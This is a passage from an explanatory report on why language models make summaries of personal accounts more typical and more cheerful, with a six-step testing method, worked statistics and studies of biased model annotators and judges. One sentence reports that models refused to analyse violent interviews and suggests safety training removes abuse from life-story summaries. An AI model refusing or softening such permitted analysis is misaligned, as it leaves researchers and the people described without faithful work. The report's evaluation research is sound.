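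Experiments show that prompts influence other kinds of shift. Reminding a model that dogs typically have four legs made it worse at counting legs, and telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to keep uncertain statements uncertain helped it do so in summaries for clinicians. None of the studies covered here included the equivalent test for hopeful prompts, which would be inexpensive. In that test, a model would summarise the same life stories in response to a hopeful, a neutral and a gloomy question.

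Models can also favour positive wording when the prompt offers both positive and negative options. The options in one test from *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* included a positive framing and a negative one that mentioned a "10% failure rate". Every model overwhelmingly chose the positive framing, except Qwen-3.6 when the test was in English. A summariser with the same preference could soften a source without stating anything false. But the test doesn't show where the preference comes from, and the same study found no common direction in tasks involving emotions.

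### Which causes have the best evidence

The strongest evidence supports generic knowledge from pretraining as a cause of typicality shifts. The colour study shows that large models have this knowledge, and the leg-counting experiment shows that they make fewer errors when they can't use it. That experiment used pictures, so the evidence is weaker for written sources, which are harder to misread.

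Prompts come next, because researchers can change the prompt alone and see the descriptions change. There is good evidence that prompts can make descriptions more typical and strip out uncertainty, but the effect of hopeful prompts is still a very plausible assumption.

Raters' preference for familiar text ranks third among the possible explanations. Zhang and colleagues measured it in thousands of comparisons, and their derivation is sound, but the effect may be small for a whole summary. The preference can also only amplify a tendency the model already has. In two model families, most of the predictability appeared before preference training began.

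The positive lean of ordinary language ranks fourth, since the evidence for it is one model's ratings of small sums of money. Training on model-written descriptions ranks fifth because it is a plausible cause, but the LLark paper only suggests it. Safety training belongs near these two. It probably explains some of the missing abuse in life stories, since similar models openly refused to analyse violent interviews, but it can't explain why a summary of a rainy week at the seaside would be cheerful.

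Of the causes that would make descriptions more typical or more positive, a direct preference for positive words among raters or reward models has the weakest support, though it is probably the most popular explanation. The reward models' scores changed with the question, the sentiment-drift results contradict the explanation given for them, and Piterman and colleagues' suggestion that preference training causes models to misread gestures is untested. Reporting bias ranks last because on its own it would make descriptions less typical.

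The typicality shift has better explanations than the positivity shift. Developers could look for a better explanation of the positivity shift by having copies of one model from each stage of training describe the same happy, neutral and unhappy sources. The copies of OLMo-2 that Nik Khah and Bahreini used are already public.

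## How to test a model for the bias

The bias rate is enough to test for the bias when a question has one typical answer, as a question about a dog's legs does. A summary of a holiday doesn't, and it can go wrong by leaving things out, softening the wording or changing the emphasis. A small team could use the six steps below to test summaries of personal accounts like the one about the cottage.

### Step 1: choose the accounts

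The accounts should range from very unhappy to happy and from common to unusual, in every combination. If all the unusual accounts are also sad, a tester can't tell whether a model makes accounts more typical or more cheerful. The cottage week is both unusual and sad, so the collection also needs happy unusual accounts, like the week of counting freight trains, and ordinary holidays, some that went well and some that went badly.

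Where possible, writers should label their own emotions, because other people often get them wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 social media users label the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Six other people and five language models then labelled each post. Their agreement with the writers (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models did better than the people, mainly because they found half of the emotions the writers had reported, while the people found less than a third. One writer posted only "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism.

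Annotators' mistakes about negative feelings matter most when testing for this bias. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' own labels for their messages with those of outside annotators. In one of the mismatches, customers reported annoyance and annotators read the message as neutral. If a study relied on such annotators, a summary that left out the annoyance would count as faithful.

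The writers' labels also have a drawback, because a summary can include only what is in the text, and few readers would find optimism in the remark about the dove. Researchers should also have several readers rate the valence of each account from −1 to +1, and use those ratings as the standard for the model. The writers can then rate the summaries, as participants in the deliberation study rated how well a summary reflected their opinions.

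### Step 2: change one detail

For each account, the researchers write a second version that differs in one detail. Replacing the dead seal with a live one makes the account more positive. Replacing the tinned peaches with fish and chips makes the evening more ordinary without making it much happier. The gender swaps in the care-record study work the same way. The unusual version should be the original in half of the pairs, because edited sentences may read less naturally and models may drop them for that reason.

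Changing a detail can also change how important it is. A dead seal matters more to the story than a live one, so a good summary should mention it more often. Readers should rate the importance of the detail in both versions, and the researchers should discard pairs with very different ratings.

Suppose a model summarizes 40 pairs of texts, each pair with an ordinary and an unusual version of a detail. The model keeps the detail in both summaries for 17 pairs and in neither for 8. It keeps only the ordinary version for 12 pairs and only the unusual one for 3. The 25 pairs in which it treats both versions the same way show no preference. If the model had no preference, each of the other 15 pairs would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen about 3.5 per cent of the time. This result would therefore be fairly good evidence of a typicality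 shift.

### Step 3: find out what the model writes without the account

A *blind baseline* is what the model writes when it is told the kind of source but not given the source itself. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, used one to find a model's default assumptions, such as that strawberries are red, so they could write training examples that contradict them.

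A language model that isn't given the answer first writes three questions about the colour of strawberries: a direct question, a sentence with a blank, and a question in an everyday setting. A program rejects any question that names a colour, such as "Is a strawberry red?" The model under test then answers each question ten times without a picture, which gives 30 answers. Another check merges near-synonyms, so "crimson" counts as "red". If at least 24 of the 30 answers are "red", the researchers treat the fact that strawberries are red as an entrenched assumption. Another colour can serve as the surprising alternative only if it appears in at most 6 answers.

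Thirty answers give only a rough estimate. If 24 match, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 90 per cent, and the range should be wider because answers to the same question tend to be alike. Thirty answers are enough to separate strong assumptions from weak ones, but not to rank the strong ones.

For the cottage account, the blind prompt could be "Write the summary you would expect of a woman's account of a November week at a seaside cottage with her mother", in three wordings. Suppose 25 of the 30 blind summaries call the week relaxing and none mentions a broken boiler. If the summary of the real account calls the week relaxing, the word probably comes from the model's idea of such holidays, whereas a mention of a broken boiler is more likely to be a random invention.

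The blind prompt should keep the wording of the real task, except for anything that reveals the tone, such as "a difficult week". If Subbiah and colleagues ran their life-story prompt without an interview, they would see how often "resilience" appears when the model has no person to describe. The positionality portrait doesn't measure this.

The accounts should also be unpublished. *Attention Flows* (2026) had models summarise stories from the title and author alone as well as from the full text. A model may have memorised the plot of a well-known book, so the summary it writes without the text combines knowledge of that book with a general idea of novels.

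Another control keeps the source the same and changes whom the question is about. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) showed models the exact questions from behavioural tests and asked them to predict their own behaviour. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the models' real behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general", so the answers apparently contained little about the particular model. One could give a model the cottage account and ask how the writer felt about the week, then how people in general would feel about such a week. If the two kinds of answer match the writers' own labels equally well, even for unusual accounts, the model may be reporting what people usually feel.

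The model should also summarise each real account several times. Ling and colleagues measured how often every one of k answers, picked at random from n, is the typical one:

share = C(p, k) / C(n, k)

Here p is the number of typical answers among the n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 6 of 8 summaries leave out the brother's death, two summaries picked at random will both leave it out in 15 of 28 cases, or 54 per cent. In Ling and colleagues' tests with pictures, the share of cases in which every answer picked was typical was 14 to 18 percentage points lower for eight answers than for one. So for some pictures, a model that gives the typical answer once will give a different one if asked again.

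### Step 4: score each claim

Two people list the claims in each account before they read any summary. They then record what happened to each claim, without knowing which model wrote the summary. Suppose a model summarises the cottage account like this:

> The writer and her mother spent a rainy November week at a cottage. They ate simple meals and saw some wildlife, and the writer has no plans to return.

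| Claim in the account | In the summary | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It rained | "rainy" | Kept |
| The writer would not go again | "has no plans to return" | Softened |
| They ate tinned peaches in the car | "simple meals" | Generalised |
| They found a dead seal | "some wildlife" | Generalised |
| The brother had died | Nothing | Dropped |
| The mother would not go into the restaurant | Nothing | Dropped |
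| The mother sat beside the seal for an hour | Nothing | Dropped |

"Softened" means that the summary reports the same thing in a milder form, and "generalised" means that it replaces the particular thing with a broader category. Calling the dead seal "wildlife" fits both codes, since it also omits that the seal was dead. The coders need a rule for such cases, such as choosing "generalised" whenever a reader couldn't tell from the summary what the thing was.

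A summary can also generalise a claim, for example by turning one refusal to enter a restaurant into "her mother avoids restaurants". Peters and Chin-Yee counted such changes in summaries of research.

Many checks of factual accuracy start from the summary instead of the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* splits the summary into claims and looks for evidence for each one, so it can catch an invented beach walk but can't detect that the brother was left out. Its default method also accepts evidence from the web, which might confirm that the village has a lovely beach even though the woman never mentioned one. A second version uses only the source, so it suits personal accounts better. Coders should list details added by the summary separately and compare them with the blind baseline.

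### Step 5: compare what the model keeps

Suppose 40 people each write an account, and two invented models, A and B, summarise them. The researchers pick four claims from each account: one ordinary and good, one ordinary and bad, one unusual and good, and one unusual and bad. Each writer has rated their four claims as equally important, and each type of claim appears equally often in each of the four positions. The table shows what happened to the 40 claims of each type.

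| Model and type of claim | Kept | Softened | Generalised | Dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, ordinary and good | 32 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A, ordinary and bad | 30 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A, unusual and good | 18 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| A, unusual and bad | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| B, ordinary and good | 33 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B, ordinary and bad | 17 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| B, unusual and good | 31 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B, unusual and bad | 15 | 14 | 3 | 8 |

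Each model kept 96 of the 160 claims, or 60 per cent. But Model A mostly lost unusual claims, often by generalising them, while Model B mostly lost negative ones, often by softening them. The next table gives the gaps in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Difference in the share kept | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary minus unusual | 35 (21 to 49) | 5 (−10 to 20) |
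| Good minus bad | 5 (−10 to 20) | 40 (26 to 54) |

Each comparison involves two groups of 80 claims. If the model keeps a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, the interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/80 + p₂(1 − p₂)/80)

Model A clearly has a typicality shift, and Model B clearly has a positivity shift. Each model could also have a smaller amount of the other shift, because a measured gap of 5 points could be a true gap of 15.

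This formula treats the claims as independent, but four claims from one account share a writer, a subject and a summary. A real study should draw whole accounts at random, with replacement, thousands of times and see how much the gap varies. Nik Khah and Bahreini resampled whole story prompts for the same reason.

Few real accounts contain four such neatly matched claims. Researchers can instead score all the claims and fit a model such as

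log-odds of keeping a claim = β₀ + β₁ × unusual + β₂ × bad + β₃ × importance + β₄ × position + account effect

Here "unusual" and "bad" are 1 or 0, and the account effect allows for accounts whose claims are all hard to summarise. A negative β₁ indicates a typicality shift, and a negative β₂ indicates that bad claims fare worse than good ones. A model that drops odd but unimportant asides could look biased without the importance term. The position term is needed because writers often leave complaints until the end, so a model that gives more weight to the beginning could also look biased.

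### Step 6: fit the slope and intercept

The invented accounts fall into five groups of eight, and each model summarises every account five times. Readers then rate how positive or negative the summaries are, on the same scale they used for the accounts. The table shows the average ratings.

| Accounts | Model A's summaries | Model B's summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.80 | −0.32 | −0.59 |
| −0.50 | −0.13 | −0.32 |
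| −0.20 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| +0.10 | +0.13 | +0.29 |
| +0.40 | +0.31 | +0.60 |
| Average: −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both models raise the valence by 0.20 on average, so telling them apart requires fitting the line from earlier, output valence = a + b × source valence. Suppose that we average the ratings of the five summaries of each account, and that these averages scatter around each model's line with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95 per cent intervals are then as follows.

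| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope b | 0.51 (0.36 to 0.66) | 1.00 (0.85 to 1.15) |
| Intercept a | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.17) | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) |

Model A flattens the accounts, and Model B raises them all by about the same amount. Model A's line also indicates the valence it pulls accounts toward. This is the valence that the line leaves unchanged, where a + b × valence = valence, so it equals a / (1 − b), or about +0.2. If the blind summaries from step 3 also average about +0.2, that supports the idea that the model mixes each account with its own default. If they average +0.7, the flattening needs another explanation.

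Random errors in the ratings of the original accounts also lower the slope, so a slope below 1 doesn't always mean the model is biased. To measure this effect, researchers can have a second group of readers rate the same accounts and fit the second ratings against the first. If that slope is 0.85, summaries that changed nothing would also get about 0.85. Summaries of the same length written by people would show how much flattening comes from summarising itself.

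Forty accounts are enough to tell these two models apart but not to detect mild flattening. Narrowing the interval for the slope to ±0.10 would take about 90 accounts with the same spread. Having the model write more summaries of the same 40 would reduce only the scatter that comes from differences between repeated summaries.

### Can a reader find the right account?

A *matching test* checks for typicality shifts without a list of claims. Readers get a summary and several accounts of the same kind, then pick the account the summary describes. A summary like "a quiet week by the sea with simple meals" could fit half the accounts.

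*GLIMPSE* (Darrin, Arous and colleagues, 2024) used such a test on summaries of peer reviews. In its example, one reviewer writes that a paper is well written but its theory needs clarification, and another writes that it is well written and should be accepted. "The paper is well-written" could summarize either review, while "I believe it should be accepted" identifies the second. GLIMPSE selects sentences that distinguish a review from other reviews of the same paper. The table shows how often people identified the right review.

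| Summary | Correct | Average length in characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLIMPSE | 93.75% | 111 |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 85.18% | 1,920 |
| A conventional summary of several reviews | 0% | 268 |

The Llama summaries were about 17 times as long as GLIMPSE's, so they had far more chances to include a distinguishing detail. A fair matching test should compare summaries of similar length. The 0 per cent score is lower than guessing would give, so it probably reflects something about the procedure as well as how generic those summaries were.

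Darrin and colleagues also replaced the reader with a program. It gives each review a probability of being the source and measures how far these probabilities are from being equal. With N possible sources, the score in bits is

uniqueness = Σ P(source) × log₂(N × P(source))

With four holiday accounts, the score ranges from 0 for a summary that fits them all equally well to 2 for a summary that fits only one. If the program gives the right account a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the score is about 0.64.

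*Group-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Memory Difference Encoding and Attention* (2025) tested captions by asking people to pick the picture each caption described from a group of similar ones. They picked the right picture 61.9 to 69.5 per cent of the time, depending on which program wrote the caption.

A low score can also result from a source that has little to distinguish it. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026), a study of programs that search for pictures, found that many failures involved generic captions that fit several pictures. Captions that named a detail, such as a desk with two monitors, were more successful. Likewise, an account of an ordinary holiday is hard to pick out from similar accounts, even with a good summary. Researchers should therefore compare models on the same accounts and with the same alternatives.

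Researchers can run a version of the test with less work by shuffling the texts. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) compared a model's comments on scientific papers with reviewers' comments on the same papers, then with reviewers' comments on different papers from the same field. If the overlap hardly fell, the model's comments were generic. The same method could work with summaries and accounts, but the program that measures overlap must count "ableism" and "discrimination" as different.

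A matching test can miss a positivity shift. Readers would immediately match "A delightful week of tinned peaches and a seal" to the cottage account, even though the summary is too cheerful. The altered accounts from step 2 can help. If the alternatives include a version in which the seal is alive and the writer hopes to return, readers who get the cheerful summary should pick that version instead of the original.

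### Annotators with their own bias

Having people rate hundreds of texts is expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested how three 7-billion-parameter models label tweets that people had already labelled. The *false benign rate* is the share of harmful tweets that the model labels harmless, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless tweets that it labels harmful.

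| Task and model | False benign rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive language, Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language, Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language, Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Hate speech, Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech, Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech, Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Kotte calls Zephyr's reluctance to label tweets as offensive *leniency*, and Mistral's and Qwen's overuse of the hate speech label *overcorrection*. These tendencies vary by category, since for offensive language Mistral and Qwen had higher false benign rates than false alarm rates.

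The third fault, *neutrality*, resembles flattening. In a set of tweets about abortion, 67.5 per cent opposed it, but Zephyr labelled only 27.9 per cent as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9 per cent that way. All three overused the label for no stance. Prompting Mistral to be safe and fair lowered its figure to 37.1 per cent, and letting it reason first raised it to 53.9 per cent, still well below the true share. Kotte tested stance only on abortion, and larger or newer models may behave differently.

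Zephyr labelled exactly the right share of the 500 tweets as hate speech (43.0 per cent), but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets (31.6 per cent) and wrongly flagged about 68 of the 285 others (23.9 per cent). The framing-change fraction is based on changed labels on individual texts, so an annotator like Zephyr could produce many false changes even if its totals were perfect.

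An annotator's bias can also hide a bias in the summaries. If the annotator rated every text at half its true valence, Model B from the worked example would keep its slope of 1.00, because the ratings of the accounts and the summaries would shrink equally. But its intercept would fall from 0.20 to 0.10, which would hide half of the positivity shift. If people rated the accounts and this annotator rated only the summaries, a perfectly faithful model would have a slope of 0.5 and appear to flatten everything.

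Kotte recommends first checking the annotator on 50 to 100 texts that people have labelled. A sample that size would reveal leniency as strong as Zephyr's, but not small errors. If 43 of 100 texts are harmful and the annotator misses about a third of them, the 95 per cent interval for its false benign rate is roughly ±14 percentage points. For the test described here, the checked texts should include both accounts and summaries, in case the annotator treats people's writing differently from models'.

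### Judges that prefer predictable text

Language models also judge which of two texts is better. A judge that prefers predictable writing may reward summaries that make an account more typical. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave predictable text higher scores than people did. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's own experiment, described earlier, training did little to strengthen this preference.

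Before measuring any preference, they checked each judge by asking it to choose between a story and the same words in random order. When asked which was "better", every judge chose the real story at least 88 per cent of the time. But when asked which was "more creative", all the trained judges failed the check, and one chose the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time.

The judges were also poor at noticing when a story answered a different prompt. When asked to pick the better of two stories, they chose the one that fitted the prompt only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A judge with this weakness would struggle to tell whether a summary fits its account. Before using a judge, researchers should have it choose between an accurate summary of an account and an equally well-written summary of a different account. They should also show each pair in both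 orders and compare summaries of similar length, since order and length both affected the choices of Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges.

### Scores that favour typical pictures

Programs that check whether a picture matches its description can have a similar bias. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests for this with pairs of generated pictures. In one pair, the description calls for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. A program fails if it scores the cat picture at least as high as the cockroach picture.

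The table shows how often people and two programs preferred the correct picture. CLIPScore measures the similarity between a picture and a text, and GPT-5 scored how well each picture matched the description.

| | Animals | Objects | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human majority | 91% | 82% | 86% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 54% | 51% |

A program that couldn't see the branch and had no preference between the animals would be right about half the time. CLIPScore did much worse, which suggests that it favours typical pictures. The evidence that GPT-5 is biased is weaker, because its results are close to chance and equal scores count as failures. It may have given many pairs the same score.

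Roy and colleagues then trained their own program, ProtoScore, which preferred the correct picture 91 to 98 per cent of the time. However, the correct picture in their pairs is always the less typical one, so ProtoScore could have learned to prefer unusual pictures whether or not they match the description. Researchers could check this with pairs in which the more typical picture is correct, such as one where the cat has the right number of branches and the cockroach doesn't. A judge of summaries needs the same check, using some ordinary accounts for which the ordinary summary is correct.
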